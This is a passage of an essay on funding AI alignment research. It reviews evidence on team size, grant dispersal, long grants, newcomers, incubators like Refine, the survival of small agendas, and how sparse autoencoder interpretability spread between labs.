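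Evans recommends something close to hits-based funding. He told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, that "you need to act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and pay for many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. But one of his own results complicates this advice. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. The reason might be cautious reviewers, applicants who expect cautious reviewers, or the duty to carry out whatever the proposal promised. A hits-based funder could perhaps avoid all of these problems, but nobody has shown that it would end up funding the small teams that do disruptive work.

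Three features of the data limit what they can show about alignment. First, the pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mostly at conferences and the database covered only journals. Much alignment research also appears at conferences or on forums. Second, a team here is the list of authors on a paper, so three people at Google DeepMind who write a paper together count as a small team, as do three friends working on a grant. Third, someone who spends a year on a bad idea and publishes nothing doesn't appear at all, so the data don't include a failure rate for small teams.

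### The dispute over the disruption index

The index has a technical problem that may have produced the whole result. Suppose the new paper had also cited a popular methods paper. One of the six papers that had cited only the new paper also cites the methods paper, as do ninety others that cite nothing else in the example. The three groups would then contain five, three and 92 papers, and the score would fall from 0.4 to (5 − 3)/100, or 0.02, even though the new paper's content was the same. Larger teams cite more papers on average, so they could get lower scores for that reason alone.

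Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, analyzed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. After controlling for reference list length and citation count, they found that disruption rose slightly with team size among teams of three or more. The gap between teams of two and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they consider noise. They explain that the original effect looked so large because Wu and colleagues mostly used percentile rankings. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking.

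Wu's group replied that the five years of citations Petersen and colleagues had counted were too few, because small teams' papers often take longer to be noticed. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) also found that larger teams had higher disruption scores when they counted citations over five years. When they counted over about ten years or more, larger teams had lower scores. In a set of 676,831 papers from 2005, the relationship after twenty years was the opposite of the one after five.

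The argument resumed in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), which analyzed 47 million papers. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo authors, then recalculated the index. Larger teams now scored higher, whether citations were counted over two years, thirty years or without limit. Deleting references also changes which predecessors a paper appears to have, so Huang and Xie treat this as a check on the index and make no causal claim.

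They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time, using the same formula, and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers by teams of ten or more. To see whether the new index gives important work higher scores, they tested it on six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize papers. A celebrated paper had a 94 to 98% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen ordinary one. With the old index the chance was 26 to 79%, and in two collections ordinary papers usually scored higher.

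Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Davis's paper on condensation scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Of the 107 Nobel papers that the old index classes as developmental, the new one classes 106 as disruptive.

A famous paper will score well on the new index almost regardless of what it did. Suppose a paper with 1,000 citations cites a minor work with 150. At most 150 papers can cite both, so at least 850 cite the new paper without the minor one, and its score against that reference is at least 0.7. Most reference lists contain many minor works, and averaging gives each of them as much weight as the one paper that the new work really builds on. This effect could explain much of the new index's success with prizewinners. It could also explain some of larger teams' higher scores, since they tend to collect more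 citations.

Lin, Yang and Wu then compared papers with the same number of references, such as 20 or 30. Papers with several authors were still more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% most developmental. This supports the original claim about large teams. It is weaker evidence for the claim about small teams, since a solo paper can avoid the developmental extreme without being disruptive.

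Both sides now correct for the length of reference lists but still disagree about the direction of the effect. Wu's group is defending its own finding, and Huang and Xie's index has its own bias. If the effect is as small as Petersen and colleagues estimate, its direction hardly matters to a funder, and team size seems a poor guide to whether a project will open a new line of research.

### Large fields

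A field may also grow so large that new ideas struggle to get attention. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans (a co-author of the team-size study) examined 90 million papers. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's essay, summarizes their finding that as a field produces more research, each new paper gets less of its attention, established papers keep their place, and accepted ideas become harder to challenge.

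Human genetics may be an example. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists neglect highly promising genes that they could study with existing technology. Possible reasons include grant support and the career prospects of junior researchers. The paper also cites an earlier study of 250 fields, which found that research topics become more fixed as the number of publications per year grows.

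This correlation has more than one possible explanation. A field might both grow large and keep citing the same papers because those papers were right. Alignment also had only about 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count, far fewer than the fields where this happens. The finding matters more if the field grows at least tenfold, as Hobbhahn and Kidd want. If most newcomers extend a few popular agendas, they may make those agendas harder to question.

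### Many small grants

Dispersal refers to how many people share the money, regardless of how many work together. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) compared grant money with publications and citations over about four years for each of 374 Canadian university researchers. The researchers worked in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution, and all held grants from the same federal agency.

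They assumed that impact grows as some power b of funding. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles its holder's impact. If b is 0.5, doubling the grant raises impact by only 41%, and the funder would do better to give the extra money to someone else. Most of their estimates of b were below 1.

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
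| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Impact varied widely among researchers with similar grants, which also favors spreading the money. A funder that backs two people instead of one has two chances of finding an unusually productive researcher. On average, the best paper from a researcher with a double grant got 14% fewer citations than the best paper from two researchers with single grants. Two single grants also produced 20% more very highly cited papers than one double grant. Fortin and Currie describe each grantee as an experiment, much as in the fifty-bet calculation.

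In Fortin and Currie's study, grant size explained between 3% and 28% of the differences in impact. All of the grants were modest, so the study can't show what happens with very large ones. The funded researchers may also have had other money that Fortin and Currie didn't know about. Kieron Flanagan, a science policy lecturer at the University of Manchester, told Times Higher Education, in *Concentrate cash, dilute impact, scientists warn*, that the result was plausible but relied on a narrow definition of impact.

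Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, collected data on the grants that 12,720 researchers in Québec received from more than 900 organizations over fifteen years. In health research and the social sciences, about a fifth of the researchers held 80% of the funds. Returns diminished in every field, for both the number of papers and their citations, and the researchers with the most money didn't stand out on either measure. But Mongeon and colleagues assumed that applicants split each grant equally, which may be far from what happened. Some researchers also probably had large grants because their experiments were expensive.

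*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. On balance, the arguments in this literature favored dispersal, and many of the empirical studies found flat or diminishing returns to larger grants.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also lists serious arguments for concentrating funding, including that small groups often lack the critical mass for productive exchange, and that some science needs telescopes, accelerators or supercomputers that no small grant could buy. Past performance is also a good predictor of future performance, so concentrating money on the best researchers is defensible in principle. Fortin and Currie's data partly support this. A researcher's earlier impact was the best predictor of later impact, but researchers whose grants increased did not produce more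 as a result.

Another difficulty in applying these results to alignment is that the Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and field work, while the universities paid the professors' salaries. A funder that split one grant between two professors therefore got the second professor's time without paying for it. An independent alignment researcher usually has to live on her grant, so splitting it with a second researcher would leave two people's living expenses to cover.

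A year of solo work costs about $92,000 for living and $52,000 for compute. For $288,000, a funder could support two people on those terms or one person with $196,000 for compute, which is 3.8 times as much compute as either of the two would have. If impact depends on the research money in the way Fortin and Currie assume, the two people would have more combined impact than the one only if the exponent b is below about 0.52.

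All three Canadian estimates are below this line for the number of very highly cited papers, which is the closest measure to what a hits-based funder wants, and above it for total citations. Nobody knows the right value for compute in alignment, and it is probably lower for theoretical work, but the case for splitting grants is clearly weaker when every additional grantee needs a salary. It is weaker still if every grantee also needs a supervisor, which the professors in these studies didn't.

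### Long grants that tolerate failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, gives biologists long-term support and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, have short review cycles and fixed deliverables, and are unlikely to be renewed if the researcher fails. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether this difference changes what scientists produce. They followed 73 life scientists up to 2006, all appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995, according to an MIT article reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009).

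HHMI picks excellent scientists, who would probably have done well anyway. Azoulay and colleagues therefore built a comparison group of NIH-funded scientists with similar accomplishments. They gave more weight to those whose records made an HHMI appointment more likely, a method called propensity-score weighting. They then compared how each group's output changed over time. If the HHMI group went from two major papers a year to five while the comparison group went from two to three, they would credit the program with two of the HHMI group's three extra papers.

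The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. They also had more flops, papers that were cited less than their own weakest earlier work, and their research moved in new directions. People who favor hits-based funding would predict this pattern. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers need to believe that nobody will punish them for short-term failures.

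Tolerance of failure may not have caused all of this. HHMI appointments also bring prestige and generous funding. HHMI may also have seen promise that publication records didn't show, in which case its scientists would have outperformed the others under either funder. The group was also small, with only 73 people.

The HHMI study is still a good reason to give experienced researchers long grants instead of reviewing them every six months, but it is less useful for deciding how to fund newcomers. When a proven scientist has a bad year, her funder can reasonably attribute it to bad luck or an ambitious project. A newcomer's bad year might also mean that she chooses problems poorly, and a funder that had promised her five years of support would find this out late. The study is therefore not an argument against staged funding for a MATS fellow, although it suggests that the first stage should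 be long enough for her to fail at something and recover.

### Inexperienced researchers

*Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) is the only study here that looks directly at newcomers. It analyzed 29 million articles from 1941 to 2020 and defined a beginner as an author with no earlier publications. Teams with a larger share of beginners scored higher on the disruption index in all 19 disciplines and all eight decades, and all-beginner teams scored highest. The correlation across all papers was only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in disruption scores.

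Beginner-heavy teams got fewer citations overall, though their most disruptive papers did well. These teams also cited less popular papers. Kamal and Baten take this as a sign of broader reading, but it probably raises the disruption score by itself, because a paper whose references have few other citations avoids the fall from 0.4 to 0.02 in the earlier example. A second measure, based on whether a paper cites unusual combinations of journals, doesn't have this problem, and beginner-heavy teams scored higher on it too.

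Even if beginners write more original papers, they may not do well alone. The beginners who never finished a paper are the main worry about giving newcomers independent grants, and they are missing from the data. A beginner in this sense may also have had years of training. In some disciplines, doctoral students publish without their supervisors' names, so an experienced person could still have contributed a lot to a paper that lists only beginners as authors.

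The other studies provide even less evidence on whether newcomers need supervision. Small teams of authors often have a senior scientist in charge, the Canadian grantees were university researchers, and HHMI chose people who had already proved themselves. The favorable results about small teams, dispersed grants and long horizons are all consistent with having newcomers spend their first years under supervision.

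Kamal and Baten found that, among teams with the same share of beginners, those whose other members had written disruptive papers before produced more disruptive work. For supervision, this suggests that a fellow with a strange idea might do best in a small group with someone who has already made one work. But beginners who join such people may have been more adventurous from the start.

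## How often new alignment agendas succeed, and how different they are

Alignment has far less data on new research directions than biology or physics. Adam Shimi's incubator Refine tried to produce new directions directly, by turning its five participants into researchers with their own radically different agendas.

### Refine

Shimi ranked resourcefulness above access to unusual ideas when choosing participants, and ranked understanding of alignment last. Two of the five knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. According to Conjecture, four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia.

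The program ran from August to October 2022. Before it began, participants read five different accounts of the alignment problem, by John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and others. Whenever a participant proposed an idea, Shimi discussed its assumptions, interesting parts and failings with them. If this raised new questions, the participant worked on those. If the idea led nowhere or seemed less important than others, the participant wrote it up and started another. Wentworth and Hubinger were also among the five outside judges.

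In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the program's results as 0 out of 5. A few weeks after it ended, two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but neither was radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing a bet, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

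How successful the program looks depends heavily on the goal used to judge it. When Shimi announced it, he also said he wanted each participant to finish with an idea worth funding for another six months. Two of the five may have met that standard. Participants also published about 25 posts, some of which Shimi found exciting. All five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had helped them more than what they would have done otherwise. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though he also got negative feedback.

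Shimi blamed three parts of his own design. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He had also not selected strictly enough. He now thought participants should be able to cope with the emotional and financial strain of independence, generate their own ideas, and learn from mistakes, and should want to start conceptual alignment work at once. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these. Finally, he thought the program had spent too much time on two of his own concepts and should have started with an overview of existing research and attempts to find holes in people's models of alignment.

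The last change partly conflicts with the original plan, because even a quick tour would introduce newcomers to other people's assumptions early. Shimi seems to have found that people need much of the field's existing knowledge before they can produce a useful alternative to it.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to invent new agendas, because it left them to work out what would solve alignment. He thought this could be reasonable if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas himself. But he had a plan for studying why alignment is hard, and he considered himself worse at training people than almost any other program organizer he knew, so he planned no second cohort. For him, the program's main drawback was that it took time he could have spent on research.

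Refine had five participants, too few to estimate a success rate. If each had a 20% chance of producing a radically different agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time. A result of 0 out of 5 would be very surprising only if the success rate were above about 45%. The participants also shared a mentor and a reading list, so they weren't five independent tests. Refine is decent evidence that three months of encouragement don't reliably produce new agendas, but it doesn't show whether such a program never works or works for one person in ten.

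### Two participants a year later

The result looked somewhat better by the end of 2023. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first of the annual reviews, has an entry for the work of Tamsin Leake, one of the five. Leake wanted to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics, so that it wouldn't depend on how the AI interprets human concepts. The review estimates that about three people worked on this, with at least $438,000 in funding.

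Another participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, appears in the entry for Timaeus, a group of about ten that studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Timaeus draws on singular learning theory. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn named two junior-led agendas he would have funded, and one of them was on singular learning theory.

So a score taken a few weeks after the program was probably premature. But Refine may not have caused either outcome, since some participants were already working in alignment when they arrived, and most of the people in the Timaeus entry never attended. Leake's agenda, though unusual, also has a clear ancestor. *Appendices to the live agendas* describes it as the successor of HCH, an older proposal of Christiano's in which a person answers questions by consulting idealized copies of themselves.

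### What other programs count

In 2022, Shimi knew of no statistics on how many conceptual researchers other programs had produced. The best-known figures since then come from MATS itself, which reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety and about 10% founded organizations. MATS is also prestigious and very selective, so less famous programs may do worse, especially short or remote ones. The available figures for several other programs are also around 80%, but they are no more reliable.

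Neither MATS figure measures how many new agendas alumni started or how many of those succeeded. Suppose 100 alumni include ten founders, who work in pairs and start five organizations. If two of the five have a new agenda, and each new agenda has a 2% chance of a major success, the program would produce one major success per 2,500 alumni on average. These numbers are invented apart from the 10%, but they show that a program can have a high founding rate and still produce few major successes. Alumni who joined existing teams may also have contributed to successes, which a count of founders would miss.

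AFFINE, a month-long seminar in 2026, is closer in spirit to Refine. Its thirty participants studied the most basic difficulties of aligning an AI much more capable than people. The organizers thought that status and funding push newcomers toward work with quick results, so they told participants to spend the month thinking and not to produce anything. Good mentors were scarce, and the organizers didn't want participants to depend on them, so they built an app where participants could offer to teach each other. Linda Linsefors, one of Refine's five participants, was among the mentors.

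A month later, participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. The organizers don't put much weight on these ratings and would rather know how freely participants had thought, which they can't measure. They didn't report how many new agendas came out of the program, and one month would have been too early for a useful count. Refine's participants were also very satisfied, so a funder can't use good ratings to predict whether new agendas will follow.

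### Which small agendas last

The annual reviews allow a rough check on how many agendas survive. The 2023 edition included any agenda its compilers had heard of if at least one person had recently worked on it. The count below draws on that edition's part about understanding existing models. It includes every entry for one named group or person with at most a dozen full-time staff, plus causal abstraction, a small approach with no staff estimate. An agenda counts as surviving if the same part of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has an entry for it.

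| Agenda | Staff in 2023 | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, on how structure forms during training | 10 | Listed, 10 or more staff |
| EleutherAI's interpretability work | About 12, plus volunteers | Listed, 6 staff |
| Leap, a startup selling interpretability tools | 5 | Listed, 1 to 10 staff |
| Causal abstraction, on what makes an explanation of a model correct | No estimate | Listed, 1 to 10 staff |
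| Alignment of Complex Systems, on how language models interact | 4 | No entry in this part |
| Victor Levoso's project on whether models learn to learn | 1 | No entry in this part |

Four of the six survived the year. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. If two thirds survived every year, 13% would be left after five. That roughly fits the impression of the 2023 edition's lead compiler, who wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in his five years in the field, unless one defined them very broadly.

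A missing entry doesn't prove that the work stopped. The 2024 edition at first left out Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and whether an AI could have something similar. He commented that he was still working on it, and the compilers restored his entry. The two missing agendas in the table may also have moved elsewhere in the review. The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, so later editions may include more simply because the compilers spent more time looking.

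The selection also favors agendas that someone had noticed. A grantee who worked alone for six months, published nothing and quit would probably never appear in any edition, so the real survival rate for small independent bets is likely lower than in the table. Only one of the six entries, Levoso's, was for a single person, and it is one of the two that disappeared.

Some agendas end by becoming part of something larger. The 2023 compilers kept a "graveyard" of apparently dead ideas, but several had successors. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, had continued under other names. A proposal to train an AI to imitate a person helped by many copies of that AI had led to work on having models criticize each other's answers. OpenAI's alignment team, then about thirty people, planned to use such methods. A count of surviving agendas would treat these ideas as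 failures, though having successors doesn't establish that later researchers built on the earlier results.

An agenda can also last for years without helping anyone align an AI. Established teams change direction too. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind dropped its original ambition in 2025 but kept its staff.

### Alice and Bob

Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the agendas that last tend to be the easy ones. He compared the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there, although he lost them in the park.

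His main example is of two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who might be in a training program or on a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realizes she has no way to make progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. People can see that he is producing something, but they can't easily measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

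Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. At each funding decision, 80% of those on easy problems continue but only 20% of those on hard ones. After one decision, 40 people are working on easy problems and 10 on hard ones. After two, 32 and 2 remain. The share working on hard problems has fallen from half to about 6%, although nobody was persuaded that easy problems matter more.

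Wentworth acknowledged that this selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. He mostly assumed they aren't, and referred readers to earlier posts for the arguments. He also thought people avoid hard problems before any funder gets involved. In his account, a third researcher, Carol, notices the central difficulty, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She then finds a reason to think the easier work is useful, or doesn't think about it because her friends already assume it is.

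A similar selection could happen inside companies. In Wentworth's example, the head of an AI company hears from two safety researchers. One thinks alignment is incompatible with racing to build powerful AI. The other's view leaves some room for racing, so the company adopts a version of it. If so, moving people into established teams would concentrate them on agendas their employers find convenient.

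Wentworth blamed recruitment through effective altruist student clubs. He thought progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and he wanted to recruit people who already had both. He had tried training people instead and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. He also wanted the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. His argument favors new agendas, but it supports funding only a few of the people who apply for small grants.

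One later reviewer of the post thought most of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. The same reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and saw much of the post as a complaint that other researchers don't share his taste. A more favorable reviewer found the account of Carol insightful, but thought researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem directly.

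The first reviewer's point about tractability is the best reply. Bob's results may make the hard problem easier later, and Alice might have achieved nothing in ten more years. This depends on whether easier problems lead toward the hard ones, which researchers can't yet test. Leo Gao pointed out in another reply that most work in many fields is bad, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. A hits-based funder would accept that as long as a few researchers like Alice can keep going.

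The idea that visible progress attracts money doesn't depend on Wentworth's opinion of his colleagues. The survival table offers weak support for it. Levoso's entry was the only one of the six for which the 2023 compilers had found no output that year, and it disappeared. But funders may also have dropped projects without output because those projects were going badly. Separating the two explanations would require following people who gave up on hard problems and asking independent experts whether they should have continued.

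### How different the agendas are

The small agendas on the 2023 list look quite varied. Twenty entries are estimated to have five or fewer staff each, about fifty people in total. Besides Leake and Byrnes, they include people who want an AI to prove that its actions are safe, people who study the boundaries between an agent and its surroundings, and one person who studies how to stop an AI from making its own predictions come true. Twelve of the twenty agendas are theoretical.

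Agendas with different descriptions often share funders. Fifteen of the twenty entries name a funder, and nine of those received money from Lightspeed Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Manifund. If one of these funders changed its priorities or ran out of money, work on several unrelated ideas could stop at the same time.

Researchers also move between agendas. Joshua Engels, David Baek and Nora Belrose all appear in interpretability entries in 2024. They are also the researchers named in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), an entry about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Such moves help ideas spread, but they also mean that two entries can depend on the same few people's judgment.

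Agendas also cluster by problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that could help with specifying human values, but only six that could help with keeping an AI willing to accept correction or shutdown. Agendas that share a problem can approach it in unrelated ways, so this doesn't prove that they would fail together. The seven interpretability entries of 2024 are a clearer case, because they all depend on people being able to learn something useful about safety by studying what a model computes internally. Six of them also list value specification among the problems they might help solve.

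New organizations may not add much variety if they copy existing ones. Apollo Research was new in 2023, and the compilers placed it in the entries for capability evaluations, adversarial testing and interpretability, alongside researchers from larger organizations such as Google DeepMind. Its emphasis on deception was distinctive, but much of its work fitted into existing agendas. Simplex, which first appears in 2024 with $74,000 in announced funding, is a better example of variety. Its founders apply a theory from physics about what a system has to keep track of to predict the future, though the compilers also listed its main paper under another interpretability approach.

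A commenter on the 2023 edition thought alignment already had plenty of different perspectives, though perhaps not "meaningfully decorrelated" ones. To the commenter, the bigger problem was that people with different perspectives don't converge. Often it isn't clear exactly where they disagree, or whether they mean the same thing. If so, a funder can't tell from two proposals whether they rely on the same assumption, and would have to ask each applicant what discovery would make them abandon their approach.

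### The success rate and the correlation

Nobody knows how often a new alignment agenda leads to a major success, and counting failures is a slow way to find out. Even if all twenty of the small agendas from 2023 fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 14%. It would take about 150 failures in a row to make a rate of 2% look unlikely. But the case for fifty independent grants depends on whether the rate is closer to 2% or to 0.2%. So a funder has to rely on judgments about particular agendas, or on earlier signs such as other teams adopting a method.

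Correlation between the bets is easier to reduce. In the fifty-bet calculation, the chance of at least one success was 44% if all the bets shared one assumption. If the bets are divided evenly among five unrelated assumptions, it rises to 60%, close to the 64% for fully independent bets. The field could therefore get most of the benefit of variety from a handful of unrelated assumptions.

An uneven division helps much less. If 46 of the 50 bets share one assumption and the other four have one each, the chance is 47%. The field seems closer to this case. The 2023 compilers guessed that about 1,000 people, many of them at AI companies, were adjusting models' outputs through training, and about 80 were trying to reverse-engineer models in detail.

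Moving 16 of the 46 bets to the four neglected assumptions, so that each has five, would raise the chance from 47% to 56%. This assumes that a bet on a neglected assumption is as likely to succeed as a bet on a popular one. It also assumes that someone can find 16 people to make those bets, although Refine had trouble finding five.

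## Whether scattered alignment research adds up

A funder with fifty bets may need only one to work. But if each agenda finds only part of an answer, somebody has to put the parts together. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, argued that alignment researchers don't "stack". If they stacked perfectly, four researchers would finish in a quarter of the time one would need. Soares thought that putting several people who are able to lead on the same line of work rarely gets it done sooner.

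His claim is a problem for both sides. Suppose four leads each pursue an agenda that would take ten years and has a 2% chance of a major success. If all four joined one agenda and finished it in nine years, the field would save a year but give up three agendas, and its chance of at least one success would fall from about 8% to 2%, so merging looks like a bad idea. But if leads can't speed each other up much in one office, they probably won't combine their results from four separate offices either. The claim applies much less to leads who supervise people running experiments, which is how many established teams work.

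*A note about differential technological development*, another essay by Soares, gives a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish. Four suitable leads could solve those problems in 25 years, while two would need 50. Adding a fifth lead or a thousand extra staff would not shorten the 25 years.

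Nobody knows how much of alignment research can be divided among many people. Soares expects that work needing new concepts will be slow and sequential, while work closer to observing today's models will be easy to divide. One commenter pointed out that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily. Another replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle.

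Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, thought Soares's examples were valid but unrepresentative. Several groups already worked on mechanistic interpretability and on scalable oversight, and both areas had grown a lot. He also expected advances in AI to make the risks clearer and to make theoretical approaches testable, which would allow more parallel work. Hilton suspected that an agenda may not be very productive if someone has spent years failing to interest anyone else in it. Relying on that last point is risky for a funder, because John Wentworth's argument about hard problems implies that work on them would also lack followers.

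Another commenter mostly agreed with Soares but put part of the blame on incentives. Alignment researchers often publish on forums, where a new framework is more fun to write and wins more approval than an extension of somebody else's. An academic journal would normally reject a paper that reinvents a known concept, even if the new version is slightly more elegant. The commenter thought the field could have understood predictive systems several years sooner by building on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. That estimate is hard to check, but the incentive is plausible. It would also affect independent researchers more than employees, because independent researchers have no manager to make them read the older literature.

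### Four problems that people call fragmentation

People call alignment research fragmented when agendas rest on incompatible assumptions, groups repeat each other's work or don't share results, or nobody continues a project after its researcher leaves. A larger team would solve only some of these problems.

Concentrating talent in established teams would do little about incompatible assumptions. In most sciences, conflicting theories eventually predict different results, and an experiment can decide between them. *Disagreements about Alignment* argues that this may not happen in alignment, because the disagreements are often about AI systems that don't exist yet. Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn about those future systems from today's models, so even a clean experiment may not settle an argument. A team leader can choose one set of assumptions for everybody, but that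 only hides the disagreement.

Repeated work is much easier to prevent inside a team. If two colleagues find they are building the same probe, one can stop that same day. They may still be repeating what another organization did last year, especially if it never published the work.

A larger team can make unshared results less of a problem for its members but more of one for everyone else. Colleagues hear about each other's failures over lunch, but outsiders may hear nothing about them if the employer restricts publication.

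A larger team also helps with abandoned work, but only while its employer still wants the project.

### How sparse autoencoders spread

Hilton gave interpretability as one example of work that people can divide, and one interpretability method has a well-documented history. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one possible cause, which is that a model may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Most of these researchers worked at Anthropic.

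A sparse autoencoder is a small second network meant to undo the mixing. It converts the model's activity at one point, a vector x, into a longer list of numbers, c, each giving the strength of one candidate feature. It then rebuilds x by adding up the features in those amounts. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. If the method works, x might come out as three parts "legal text" and one part "French", with every other feature at zero.

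Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this at Conjecture later in 2022, using artificial data they had built from known features. Their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, found that the method recovered those features almost completely. The results from a small language model looked different enough to need more experiments, but the three published anyway so that others could build on the work in parallel. Someone at Anthropic soon replied that the company had been working on very similar things, and the two sides compared technical details in public.

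The original project then nearly stopped. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* explains that its researchers had found little time for it since the first report. By 2023, all three had left Conjecture, which kept the code private. Others rebuilt the experiment from the written description, with Sharkey answering their questions, and released their own code. Their write-up, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, mentions two further replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

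*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) applied the method to two open language models. The group had five members, including Hoagy Cunningham, who was affiliated with MATS, and Sharkey, who was by then at Apollo Research. To score a feature, they had a language model describe the text that activated it, then tested how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other text. The features scored better on average than those from older methods, although the advantage nearly vanished in the final layer. When the group removed a feature that responded to apostrophes, the model became less likely to predict the "s" that often follows one.

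Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) a few weeks later, on October 4. They trained autoencoders on a tiny one-layer model and found many interpretable features. They acknowledged that the earlier reports came from independent work on the same approach, done in response to the 2022 superposition paper. They also reported that they had spent a long time trying to design models that don't mix features in the first place, and had concluded that this doesn't work.

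One of Cunningham's co-authors published a comparison within days, *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*.

| | Cunningham's group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters | A custom model with roughly 13 million |
| Part of the model | The main stream of information between layers | The neurons of its only layer |
| Training data for the autoencoder | 10 million tokens (pieces of text) | 8 billion tokens |
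| Features that never activate | Left alone | Restarted during training |

Neel Nanda then repeated Anthropic's experiment on an open model and released his code and two trained autoencoders. His *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* confirmed the main result. Six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at seemed interpretable. But about 60% of the features hardly ever activated, and nearly all of these detected the same thing, which he couldn't identify. Anthropic had found far fewer such features in its main example. A reader suggested that training was gradually switching these features off.

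By February 2024, other researchers had released shared training code and ready-made autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 Small, an old open model. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Cunningham was a co-author because he had joined Anthropic. The idea had passed from a large laboratory to a smaller company, then to a few people with almost no institutional support, and back to the large laboratory.

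This history supports Hilton more than Soares. The groups quickly built on each other's work, but they had the 2022 superposition paper in common, and the main experiments were small enough to repeat. Nanda trained his autoencoders in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Someone with an unfamiliar theory of agency couldn't expect strangers to check it in a day.

### Doubts about the method

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in the method too, and had released trained autoencoders for its open Gemma models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of Nanda's team there tested whether the method was useful for detecting harmful requests from users, a practical task. Some of the requests were disguised with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). The team trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

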